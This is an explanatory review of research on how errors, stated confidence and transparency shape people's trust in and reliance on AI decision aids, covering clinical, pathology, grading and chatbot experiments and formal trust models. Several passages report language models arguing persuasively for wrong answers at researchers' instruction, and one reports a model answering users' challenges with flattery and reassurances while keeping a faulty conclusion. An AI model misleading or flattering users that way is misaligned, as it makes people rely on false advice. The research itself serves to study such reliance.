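# How Errors, Poorly Communicated Uncertainty and Low Transparency Affect Trust in AI Decision Aids

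## What trust in a decision aid is and how it is measured

A decision aid is a system that recommends an answer or an action while a person keeps the final decision. Artificial intelligence (AI) now produces many such recommendations, including diagnoses, investment plans, verdicts on whether a news claim is true, and everyday advice from chatbots. How much a person should rely on the advice depends on how often it is right, which most users can only guess from the mistakes they see, how sure the aid appears to be, and what they can find out about how it works. Research on trust in decision aids examines how people form this guess, what raises or lowers it, and whether it is accurate.

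Before a laboratory tests a tumour sample for mutations, a pathologist has to estimate what share of its cells are tumour cells. Direct DNA sequencing needs about 25%. Suppose the pathologist estimates 20%, an AI aid then estimates 40%, and the pathologist settles on 30%. If the true share is 20%, the pathologist has replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The laboratory will test a sample with too little tumour DNA and may miss a mutation.

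In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts did this task for 20 images alone, then repeated it with an aid at least two weeks later. In about 7% of the aided judgements, an expert whose unaided estimate had been on the correct side of the 25% line followed the aid to the wrong side. The aid still improved the experts' estimates overall.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

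The pathologist's move from 20% to 30% is an example of reliance, which is whatever a user does with advice, whether following it, moving towards it or rejecting it. Trust, by contrast, is an attitude, so researchers cannot observe it directly. The most common definition comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which describes trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Both conditions matter because someone who can easily check every answer does not need trust, and neither does someone who loses nothing when the answer is wrong.

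Lee and See treat trust as an attitude within a chain taken from social psychology. Beliefs about the aid shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow, which they often don't. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Using the aid also changes the user's beliefs by showing them more of what it does.

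A decision aid's trustworthiness consists of what it can do and how often it is right. Trust is calibrated when it matches this trustworthiness. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the aid's capability "overtrust" and trust that falls short of it "distrust". As an example of overtrust, they cite the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who left a faulty navigation system in charge for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Their example of distrust is operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers that would have helped them.

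Trust can match reliability on average and still have poor "resolution", in Lee and See's term, if a user gives nearly the same rating to an aid that is right 60% of the time and to one that is right 95% of the time. Lee and See also consider how specific trust is. If an aid reads one kind of image well and another badly, a user with highly specific trust follows it on the first kind and doubts it on the second.

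Losing trust is therefore not harmful in itself. If a user believes that an aid is nearly always right when it is right only half the time, losing trust after an error makes that belief more accurate. The same loss of trust would be a mistake if the aid had erred only once in a thousand cases.

### Right and wrong advice, accepted and rejected

A user can follow or reject a recommendation that is either right or wrong, which gives four possible outcomes. The two failures are over-reliance, which means following wrong advice, and under-reliance, which means rejecting right advice. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) counted all four outcomes in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. They showed 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 fictional patients each, with an AI recommendation for every patient, and deliberately made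 11 of the 21 recommendations wrong.

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance: 568 of 680 | Under-reliance: 112 of 680 |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance: 374 of 748 | Appropriate rejection: 374 of 748 |

The participants accepted 66% of the recommendations from an aid that was right 48% of the time. They over-relied on the aid far more than they under-relied on it, accepting half of the wrong advice and rejecting about a sixth of the right advice. Fifty of the responses counted as rejections came from participants who made no choice within the 45-second limit. Without those responses, participants accepted 52% of the wrong advice and rejected 13% of the right advice. An aid this inaccurate is built for an experiment, so these rates don't predict how people would use an aid in a real clinic.

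Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even specialists. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment, published by Dratsch and colleagues in 2023, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

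### How researchers measure trust and reliance

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. Users rate how far they agree with statements about the aid, such as that it is reliable or that they can predict what it will do, and the researcher averages the ratings. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) tested one such questionnaire, the 12-item Trust in Automation Scale, on a range of AI applications and found it valid and reliable. They also developed a three-item version for experiments that must measure trust often. Scores on both versions changed when the experimenters varied how trustworthy a system was. However, *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) points out that a high or low score alone cannot show that a user has good judgement.

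Part of the problem is that nobody knows what trust score out of 7 is correct for an aid that is right 80% of the time, so a rating can show whether trust moved in the right direction but rarely whether it reached the right level. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a 2021 guide to trust questionnaires, describes one about robots that partly avoids this problem by asking people to estimate what percentage of the time the machine will meet given criteria. Experimenters can then compare the estimate with the machine's record.

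The simplest measure of reliance is agreement, the share of decisions in which the user's final answer matches the advice. It wrongly counts users as following the advice when they would have given the same answer without it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 of them dealt with this by recording users' answers before and after the advice. Researchers can then count how often users switch answers, or look only at cases where the user and the aid initially disagreed.

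In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) had 13 ear specialists and trainees diagnose images alone and then, three months later, with an aid. The clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the aid's in 499 of 1,300 readings, and their second matched the aid's in 395 of those. Professors switched to the aid's diagnosis in 66% of their disagreements and junior residents in 80%. The junior residents had more reason to switch, because they had been right on 54% of the images alone, compared with 79% for the professors. The aid was right on 95%, and every group would have scored higher by always accepting its diagnosis. However, because the two readings were three months apart, some of the changes may be ordinary inconsistency.

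How often users switch to the aid's advice does not show whether they had good reason to switch. To measure this, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures in 2023. The first is how often users who start with a wrong answer switch to correct advice, and the second is how often users who start with the right answer keep it when the advice is wrong. About half of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed report these measures.

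When the answer is a number, researchers can measure partial reliance with the weight of advice, the share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice that the user moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

For the pathologist who went from 20% to 30% after advice of 40%, the weight is (30 − 20) ÷ (40 − 20) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the user ignored the advice, and 1 means that the user adopted it. The weight is negative if the user moves away from the advice and greater than 1 if the user moves past it. It is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice. Many researchers change negative weights to 0 and weights above 1 to 1, which Rosbach and colleagues warn can hide how strongly people reacted.

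Rosbach and colleagues also note that moving about halfway toward advice is generally rational when the advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate. In earlier research, however, people moved only about 30% of the way on average. They can move somewhat further when the advice comes from AI. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 400 South Korean employees divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products, then showed them a portfolio from one of two OpenAI models current in spring 2024. The mean weight of advice was 0.41, but a fifth of the participants changed nothing, while the rest moved about halfway on average (0.51).

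The measure's main limit is that it gives only the size of the move, not whether the move was wise. The pathologist's weight would still be 0.5 if the aid were right and the true share of tumour cells were 40%. Judging whether a move was wise requires the true answer, and a pension portfolio has no single right answer.

Some experimenters use money bets instead: the user stakes money on the aid's answer, so that misplaced trust costs something.

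### Why a low rating and a followed recommendation can go together

These measures agree only loosely. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that correlated trust with use and found the average correlation across people "quite low". Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI system's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Trust ratings and agreement with the system rose together (a correlation of 0.43), but differences in the ratings accounted for only 18% of the differences in agreement.

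One reason people may rely on an aid they don't trust much is that they compare it with the alternative. A nurse might think an aid is right 60% of the time and rate her trust in it at 3 out of 7. If she puts her own chances of being right on an unfamiliar case at 50%, following the aid makes sense, even if her opinion of it hasn't improved. *Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) describes a similar result from early experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant, where participants turned to unreliable automation when faults made the plant too hard to run by hand.

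Convenience also affects whether people use AI. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted their teaching assistants' knowledge more than they trusted AI, but they still took their questions to the AI because it was available at any hour and spared them the embarrassment of looking incompetent.

The clinicians in Choudhury and colleagues' study fit this pattern. Before they learned which recommendations were wrong, they rated the wrong ones about 0.8 points lower on a 7-point scale but still accepted half of them. These are group averages, so they do not prove that the same clinician doubted a recommendation and then accepted it. However, they do mean that a fall in ratings after an error is weak evidence that users have stopped following bad advice.

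### Where the research came from

The first experiments concerned industrial plants. In the pasteurisation studies of the 1980s and 1990s, people generally used automation more when they trusted it more, and their trust rose and fell with its reliability. Warning systems added the problem of false alarms. Balfe and colleagues cite a study in which the false alarm rate and transparency of a prototype collision-avoidance system influenced test pilots' trust in it.

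Balfe and colleagues doubted that laboratory results from novices would apply to experienced staff, so they studied signallers at four British rail signalling centres where automation had set train routes for decades. They found that understanding what the system was doing was a stronger element of these signallers' trust than the system's reliability. That makes sense where reliability is already high and varies little.

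Psychologists had long studied how people take advice from one another, using experiments in which a "judge" makes an estimate, hears from an adviser and then revises the estimate. In the 2010s they replaced the adviser with an algorithm. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues reported algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement even where the algorithm performs better, while Logg and colleagues reported the opposite preference in 2019.

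With language models, the advice became a conversation in which the assistant can argue for its answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) let people discuss reasoning questions with assistants that were always right, always wrong or right half the time. Here too, people's ratings partly reflected the assistant's quality even where their reliance on it did not.

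Researchers can now also study real conversations. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined about 369,000 replies to checkable chatbot answers and found that users asked for support for the answer or disputed it in 29% of them. In the other 71%, users did neither, but some may have checked the answer elsewhere, which a transcript would not show.

The definition of trust has changed less than the decision aids it is applied to. In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) still use Lee and See's wording. They measure both behavior and attitude, recording agreement with the AI on every trial and trust ratings after each phase.

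### From an event to a changed decision

Errors, poorly communicated uncertainty and low transparency can lower trust in an aid or cause people to misplace it. These factors correspond roughly to the kinds of information on which Lee and See say trust is based, namely performance (what the aid does), process (how it reaches its answers) and purpose (why its designers built it). Errors are evidence about performance. A stated confidence is a claim about performance on one case, and it misleads when it does not match how often the aid is right. Transparency concerns both process and purpose.

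In each case, a decision changes through several steps. First, something happens, such as the aid giving a wrong answer or attaching a needless warning to a right one. The user notices it and takes it as a sign about this one case, this kind of task or the aid as a whole. The user's trust changes accordingly, making them more or less willing to follow the next recommendation. This process can stop at any step. Often the user never detects an error, so their trust does not change.

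## Whether users notice that the aid is wrong

Errors that users don't notice leave their trust unchanged, so trust depends on how many errors users catch as well as how many the aid makes. Suppose an aid gives 100 recommendations, 10 of them wrong, and the user catches only 2 of the errors. To that user, the aid seems right 98% of the time. A second aid makes only 4 errors in 100 recommendations, but they are obvious and the user catches them all, so it seems right 96% of the time. The user therefore has reason to prefer the first aid, even though it is less accurate.

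Few studies record whether users noticed that the AI was wrong. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) tabulates 18 studies of how people respond to AI systems, most of which concerned false or faulty output. Nearly all of them measured whether people relied on the AI, but only two examined whether people suspected that it might be wrong. In the others, when a user rejected a false answer, it is unclear whether they spotted the mistake or just preferred their own idea.

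### How an error comes to light

A user can detect an error from their own knowledge, from a contradiction, by checking another source, or from feedback after the decision.

Users' own knowledge is the quickest of these ways to notice an error, but people often consult an aid about things they don't know. They can also be confident in a wrong answer, and are then likely to take the right one for a mistake. On the deliberately hard questions that Jones and colleagues used, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Good writing also makes real errors harder to notice. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators recognised fewer of the errors in chatbot answers as the answers became more plausible and fluent.

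Users who don't know the right answer can still notice an error when the aid contradicts itself, for instance when a chatbot gives two dates for the same event, but many wrong answers are consistent. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers whose explanations were noticeably inconsistent.

Checking a reply against other sources takes effort, and some people put in more than others. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted false information in a model's replies to 77 people who were solving quizzes, summarising articles and planning trips. Participants who accepted little of it tended to read the task carefully first and to work more independently after verifying a reply. Those who accepted a lot often copied whole paragraphs, and sometimes hesitated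 over false information but accepted it anyway.

It should be easy to check whether a cited court judgment exists. But by May 2026, a public database cited by Blanchard and colleagues had catalogued 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations. In each case, someone found the error only after it had reached a formal proceeding.

Feedback can reveal an error even to users who do not suspect one. A quiz can give feedback within seconds, but the result of a pension plan may take decades and will also depend on the markets. People can also misread feedback. DHInsights, a trade publication, describes experiments led by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas, in which doctors judged how well a treatment worked for patients whom an AI system had classified by their sensitivity to it. In one experiment, patients healed equally often with and without the treatment. The doctors failed to notice that it had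 no effect, even when they saw evidence that their patients had not healed.

### Five conversations with a right or wrong adviser

Jones and colleagues (2026) ran four preregistered experiments to test how much feedback matters. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and stated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser was usually an OpenAI language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer.

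The adviser was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations. It agreed with the participant's first answer in two of the four. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed, so the researchers could count how many participants switched to its answer. Some participants learned the right answer after every conversation, while others never did.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Mean confidence in own answer to last question | Switched to adviser that had been right 100% of the time | Switched to adviser that had been right 50% of the time | Switched to adviser that had been right 0% of the time |
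|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, AI | Yes | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, AI | No | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, AI | Yes | 95% | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3, AI | No | 95% | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4, AI | Yes | 90% | 90% | 55% | Not tested |
| 4, human | Yes | 90% | 51% | 45% | Not tested |

With feedback, participants followed an AI adviser more often if it had a better record. Without feedback, the record made no detectable difference. In Experiment 3, participants without feedback even followed the adviser with the better record less often (38% versus 48%), though chance could explain the gap. Experiment 3 provides the strongest evidence for the effect of feedback because the researchers randomly assigned its 420 students to receive feedback or not, whereas Experiments 1 and 2 compared groups that took part at different times.

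The rates are much higher in Experiment 1 than in Experiment 3 because the two experiments ended on different kinds of question. Experiment 1 ended on a question about which the participant was very unsure, so it shows how easily an adviser can sway someone who is close to guessing. The researchers calculated that about 40% of participants would switch answers there by chance alone. Experiment 3 ended with the adviser arguing for the wrong answer to the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so it shows how often an adviser can talk someone out of a right answer. Only about 3% would switch there by chance.

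Feedback on an adviser's past answers did not reliably protect people from bad advice. In Experiment 1, 61% of participants adopted an adviser's fifth answer after seeing that its first four were all wrong. In Experiment 3, 67% gave up a correct answer when an adviser with a perfect record argued against it. These participants had read the record correctly, but they could not tell from it which answer would be wrong.

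Experiment 4 compared AI advisers with other participants acting as advisers, and gave every decision-maker feedback. Across all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65%. A perfect record made people much more likely to agree with the AI but hardly affected their agreement with the humans. The human advisers may have benefited less because they explained their answers poorly. Even when they argued for a right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI.

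Most participants relied on the AI before it had a track record. In Experiment 4, 83% switched to its answer the first time it disagreed with them. The share was 90% after four right answers, but chance could explain that rise. A later comparison that accounted for how often the advice was true showed a clearer rise, from 74%. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems tends to start high and fall when feedback exposes errors.

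### Resisting a false answer without doubting the adviser

In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, participants without feedback adopted the AI's answer 81% of the time when it was true and 48% of the time when it was false. Yet by the fifth conversation, an AI that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

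The ratings in Experiment 2 are consistent with this. Participants without feedback rated how often the adviser had said incorrect things on a 7-point scale, giving the always-right adviser 3.0 and the always-wrong adviser 4.0. They had some sense of the difference, but they had followed both advisers equally often on the last question.

Confidence in their own correct answer was people's main protection against false ones. Pooling the experiments, the researchers estimated that true answers were about 17 percentage points more persuasive than false ones to people who were 90% confident, and about 1 point more persuasive to people who were 50% confident. Self-rated expertise gave no extra protection. People who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade.

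### Are deceptive advisers a fair test?

Unlike ordinary aids, the AI advisers in these experiments were told to defend their mistakes. A user who asks an ordinary chatbot "are you sure?" may get a correction, which reveals the error. The advisers in the experiments backed down in only 8% of the conversations in which they argued for a false answer. When the AI disagreed with participants, it won them over 71% of the time if it held its position and 8% of the time if it backed down. If ordinary chatbots back down more readily, the experiments overstate how often people would accept a chatbot's errors.

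However, ordinary models do not always change their conclusions when users question them. MIT Sloan describes research by Kate Kellogg and colleagues on dozens of professionals who tried to validate a language model's output. When the professionals questioned the output, the model produced many statistics supporting its original conclusion. After further questions, its replies contained apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the conclusion stayed the same.

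In another condition of Experiment 3, participants saw no argument, only a line naming one answer as correct, much as a simple decision aid would. With feedback, 25% followed this hint on the last question if earlier hints had been right and 6% if they had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. Participants still needed feedback to tell good hints from bad, so skilful deception cannot be the whole explanation.

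An adviser that is always wrong is also unrealistic, but its errors should be easier to notice. Most real aids err less often and give users fewer chances to become suspicious. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin tested a more realistic aid in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations* (2024). They gave students a simulated chatbot that was wrong on 30% of hard quiz questions, with immediate feedback. Students were modestly better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones when it was polite than when its tone was neutral. The errors were still artificial, because the researchers had asked chatbots to write the false answers.

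*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) is a larger test of feedback, in which 450 people solved reasoning puzzles with an optional AI assistant. Hidden prompts controlled whether the assistant's answer was right. Among people who consulted it, 20% rejected its faulty advice when they received neither feedback nor a bonus, compared with 42% when they received immediate feedback and payment for right answers. With feedback and payment, people also followed right advice slightly more often (92% of the time, compared with 88%), so they were more selective and not just more suspicious. Most still followed the faulty advice. Because feedback and payment were given together, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

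Fewer experiments use errors that models make on their own. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 people used language models to work through medical scenarios. Working alone, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but the people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group. The study recorded people's decisions but not whether they noticed errors, so it cannot settle the objection.

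The exact percentages from Jones and colleagues may therefore not carry over to ordinary aids, but the need for feedback probably does. Jones and colleagues note that a model might be more persuasive when its errors are inadvertent. Even participants who had learned from feedback that their adviser was always wrong could not tell whether its errors were deliberate. They thought it about equally likely that the adviser was mistaken and that someone had instructed it to mislead them.

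### Teachers who could work out the right grade

Organisations often rely on an expert to catch an AI system's errors. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a list marking each of its five answers as correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. In the harsh version, four answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so the fair grade was 2. The researchers also randomly attributed the proposed grade to either a colleague or an AI system.

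The teachers then gave their own grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one:

grading gap = |teacher's grade − fair grade|

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have a gap of 3 points. For harsh grades, the average gap was 1.4 points when the grade supposedly came from a colleague and 1.6 when it supposedly came from AI. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label widened the gap by 0.3 points, or 22%. For lenient grades, the gaps were 1.9 and 1.8, a difference that chance could explain.

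Under both labels, the teachers' grades differed from the fair grade by more than the effect of the AI label. Teachers could work out the fair grade from the list, but their own grades were on average still about half as far from it as the proposed grade in the harsh version, and nearly two-thirds as far in the lenient one. Some of this may have been deliberate generosity, since several teachers commented that grades should reflect illness or family circumstances. But generosity would not explain why they left harsh grades lower when the proposed grades were labelled as AI.

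In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (August 2026), Megalokonomou offers an explanation: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The evidence is suggestive. Teachers' ratings of the grader's ability statistically accounted for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh grades, but they gave these ratings after choosing their own grades. Teachers also rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions, though the gap was smaller when the grade was harsh.

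Because the right grade was so easy to find, Goulas and colleagues tested deference to the AI more than detection of its errors. Their result means that an expert can have everything needed to see an error and still correct only part of it. Errors are harder to see in real marking, and time pressure and fatigue could make teachers either more or less reliant on the AI.

### What users know about hallucinations

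Most chatbot users in one survey knew that hallucinations exist, but this did not mean they could recognise one. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, between December 2024 and January 2025. Among the 187 who used language models, 82% had heard of hallucinations, 68% said they had encountered one, and another 14% were unsure whether they had.

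About half of respondents (49%) said their trust had not changed, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a large one. Some in the last group seem to have lost trust during the survey, when the researchers showed them an example of a hallucination, even though the chatbot had not become less accurate. One wrote that now "every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure".

Of the participants, 38% said they always verified what a chatbot told them, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. One participant checked answers only if they "seem wrong or unclear to me". People who check this way will catch clumsy errors but miss plausible ones, and hallucinations are usually plausible. People may also overstate how much they check, since some who said they verified everything also admitted accepting AI summaries uncritically. Participants were recruited through a university,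 LinkedIn and e-mail, so they may have been better informed than chatbot users in general. Ryser and colleagues cite a 2025 global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy.

### When low trust is good news

If people lose trust only when they detect errors, a high trust score can mean that an aid is accurate or that its users are missing its mistakes. In the first two experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants rated how likely they would be to follow their adviser in a real situation. The adviser that was wrong in all of the first four conversations scored 3.9 out of 7 among participants without feedback and 2.5 among those with feedback, who knew more and judged it more accurately.

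A company that surveyed only the second group might conclude that its aid was doing reasonably well. If it then started showing users how their decisions had turned out, trust would probably fall, even though the aid had not become worse. To interpret the fall, the company would need to know how often the aid had been wrong and how many of those errors users had caught.

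## How far an error lowers trust

Users' trust usually falls when they notice an error, but the drop can range from a point or two to a near-total loss. Its size depends largely on what they believed about the aid beforehand. Users start with an expectation of the aid, then revise their trust up or down as they see whether each recommendation is right. A questionnaire at the end of a study measures only the final level of trust, so researchers who want to measure the effect of a single error ask for a rating after every recommendation.

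*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes a 1992 study in which Lee and Moray tracked trust over 60 trials with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Trust rose slowly while the plant's automatic pumps worked and fell sharply after each of two faults the researchers had planted. In 2012, Manzey and colleagues found the same pattern with one or two failures among 20 successes. But with failures this rare, trust may have fallen so far only because each one was a surprise. Yang and colleagues therefore tested an aid that failed often.

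### Forty trials with an imperfect aid

The 75 participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, then spent four minutes writing about famous people so that the memory test would not be too easy. In each of 40 trials, they then saw two images and picked the one they remembered. They saw which image the aid recommended, chose again, and learned whether their final choice was right. Because there were only two options, this feedback also showed them whether the aid was right. They ended each trial by rating their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew that it made mistakes but not how often.

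| User's first choice | Aid's advice | User's final choice | Mean change in trust (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

The two missing combinations hardly ever occurred, because people who agreed with the aid almost never changed their answer.

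The fairest comparison of errors with successes holds the user's own answers constant. When users were right both times, trust fell 3.7 points after wrong advice and rose 1.2 after right advice. When they were wrong both times, it fell 4.2 points after wrong advice and rose 1.6 after right advice. An error therefore changed trust roughly three times as much as a success, even though some participants saw 12 errors in 40 trials. People also differed widely, with the standard deviation of the changes after an error about as large as the average change.

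Trust can change much more when people have seen little of a system. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), average trust in a robot rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after it delivered materials successfully, then dropped to 57.0 after it failed. The robot showed a happy face after the successful delivery, which may have added to the rise.

Errors do not always lower trust. In the 2025 experiment *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, trust fell after a block of trials without errors and rose after people experienced a failure. The researchers had not expected either change.

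### When the same error costs more

The same error may also lower trust by different amounts, depending on its consequences. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary patients, Mark and Brian, who have the same symptoms. A clinical decision system wrongly rates both at very low risk of colon cancer. Mark insists on a colonoscopy anyway, and his doctors find and remove the growths in time. Brian does not have a colonoscopy and develops cancer. He seems likely to lose more trust in the system than Mark does.

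People judge a decision more harshly when it happens to turn out badly, a tendency psychologists call outcome bias. It appeared in the memory experiment among users who first picked the right image and then received wrong advice. Their trust fell by 3.7 points if they kept their answer and by 5.0 if they switched to the aid's. Yang and colleagues find this worrying because the outcome depends partly on the user. Someone who catches an aid's errors suffers little from them and may go on trusting it more than its accuracy warrants.

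However, the experiment cannot fully isolate outcome bias, because participants chose whether to follow the advice. They may have kept their own answers mainly for pictures they remembered well, so the two sets of errors could differ in ways other than the outcome. The bias also appeared only for wrong advice. Right advice earned slightly more trust when the final answer was right (1.9 points versus 1.6), but chance could explain the difference. Yang and colleagues suggest that people who needed the aid to reach the right answer protected their self-esteem by giving it too little credit.

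Users also judged the aid against their own performance, which the researchers call a contrast effect. Right advice raised trust by 1.9 points when it corrected the user's mistake and by 1.2 when the user already had the answer. This may be partly sensible, since getting a difficult picture right is better evidence of the aid's ability. Wrong advice lowered trust by 5.0 points when the user had first been right and by 4.2 when both had been wrong, but this difference fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

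### Trust as a count of successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, turned the idea of a running estimate into a formula. Their model represents trust as a Beta distribution, a probability curve over the values from 0 to 1. The predicted trust, T, is the mean of that curve:

T = a ÷ (a + b)

Here *a* stands for the evidence in the aid's favour and *b* for the evidence against it. Their starting values represent what the user expects before seeing any results. Each success adds *ws* to *a*, and each failure adds *wf* to *b*.

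A user with a = 8 and b = 2 has a trust of 8 ÷ 10 = 0.80. In this example, each success adds 1 to a and each failure adds 3 to b. A second user has the same trust but ten times as much evidence, with a = 80 and b = 20.

| Evidence so far | Trust before | After one success | After one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 8, b = 2 | 0.80 | 9 ÷ 11 = 0.82 | 8 ÷ 13 = 0.62 |
| a = 80, b = 20 | 0.80 | 81 ÷ 101 = 0.80 | 80 ÷ 103 = 0.78 |

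The same error lowers the first user's trust by 18 points on a 100-point scale and the second user's by 2. An error lowers trust less after a long record because one more failure barely changes the overall proportion of failures. An error will therefore reduce a trust rating of 80 more after a week with an aid than after a year, though the two ratings look identical in a survey.

A failure would lower trust more than a success raises it even without the larger weight on failures. If both weights are 1, a success takes the first user's trust from 0.80 to 0.82, while a failure takes it to 8 ÷ 11, or 0.73, a fall four times as large as the rise. With these weights, the model follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, so this user is reasoning correctly. An aid that is right 80% of the time succeeds four times as often as it fails, so the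 rises and falls balance out and trust stays near 0.80.

In the memory experiment, failures had three times the effect of successes. An unbiased learner would show about the same difference with an aid that is right 70% to 80% of the time, and a larger one with an aid that is right 90% of the time. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) attributes the stronger effect of failures to a general finding in psychology that bad events affect people more than good ones. But a fall in trust that is larger than the corresponding rise does not by itself prove that users are unfair to the aid.

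The model predicts that the pattern reverses when trust is low, because a user who already expects the aid to be wrong learns little from another mistake. For a user with a = 2 and b = 8, a success raises trust from 0.20 to 0.27, while a failure lowers it only to 0.15, even though the failure still counts three times as much.

A heavier weight on failures does matter in the long run. If the aid is right in a fixed share *r* of cases, trust eventually settles at:

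r × ws ÷ (r × ws + (1 − r) × wf)

With equal weights, this equals *r*, so trust settles at the aid's accuracy. If failures carry more weight, trust settles below it. The table compares both predictions, on a scale of 0 to 100, with the average ratings at the end of the memory experiment.

| Aid is right | Long-run trust with equal weights | Long-run trust if failures count three times as much | Mean rating after 40 trials |
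|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70 | 44 | 57 |
| 80% | 80 | 57 | 74 |
| 90% | 90 | 75 | 82 |

The ratings rose with the aid's accuracy, so on average the many small revisions moved trust in the right direction. The ratings were also between the two predictions, as if errors counted somewhat more than successes but less than three times as much. The comparison is rough because 40 trials may be too few for trust to settle and a rating of 74 does not necessarily mean the user thinks the aid is right 74% of the time.

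### How well the model predicts trust

Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who steered four simulated drones while checking the drones' warnings of possible threats. The participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For each person, Guo and Yang fitted the model to data from the other 38 participants, that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that, then used it to predict the remaining ratings.

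The model's typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two older models had typical errors of 0.101 and 0.139, but Guo and Yang had removed the information about users' behaviour that these models normally use. Regular ratings also helped the model, whose error rose to 0.085 when it received a new rating only every 25 trials. For most participants, the model fit best when it gave failures more weight than successes.

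The model did not fit every participant. Guo and Yang sorted the participants into three types: "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust settled as the model predicts; "oscillators", whose trust kept rising and falling; and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low whatever the drones did. Four people reported very low trust almost throughout.

A more basic weakness is that the model does not account for the order of events. Under it, an aid that made all its errors last month receives the same trust as one that made them all this morning, if the totals are equal. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, showed that this describes many people poorly. They reanalysed three experiments in which 240 students classified ships with an aid whose accuracy often changed without warning. After each ship, the students estimated the probability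 that the aid's next answer would be right.

Strickland and colleagues fitted eight models to each student's estimates, including a version of the Beta model that weights successes and failures equally. For 83% of the students, one of the eight models fit clearly better than the others. Among these students, the Beta model fit best for at most 9% in any of the eight experimental conditions. The students gave the latest result far more weight than the Beta model allows. Weighting failures more heavily would not fix this, because the order of the results would still make no difference in the model.

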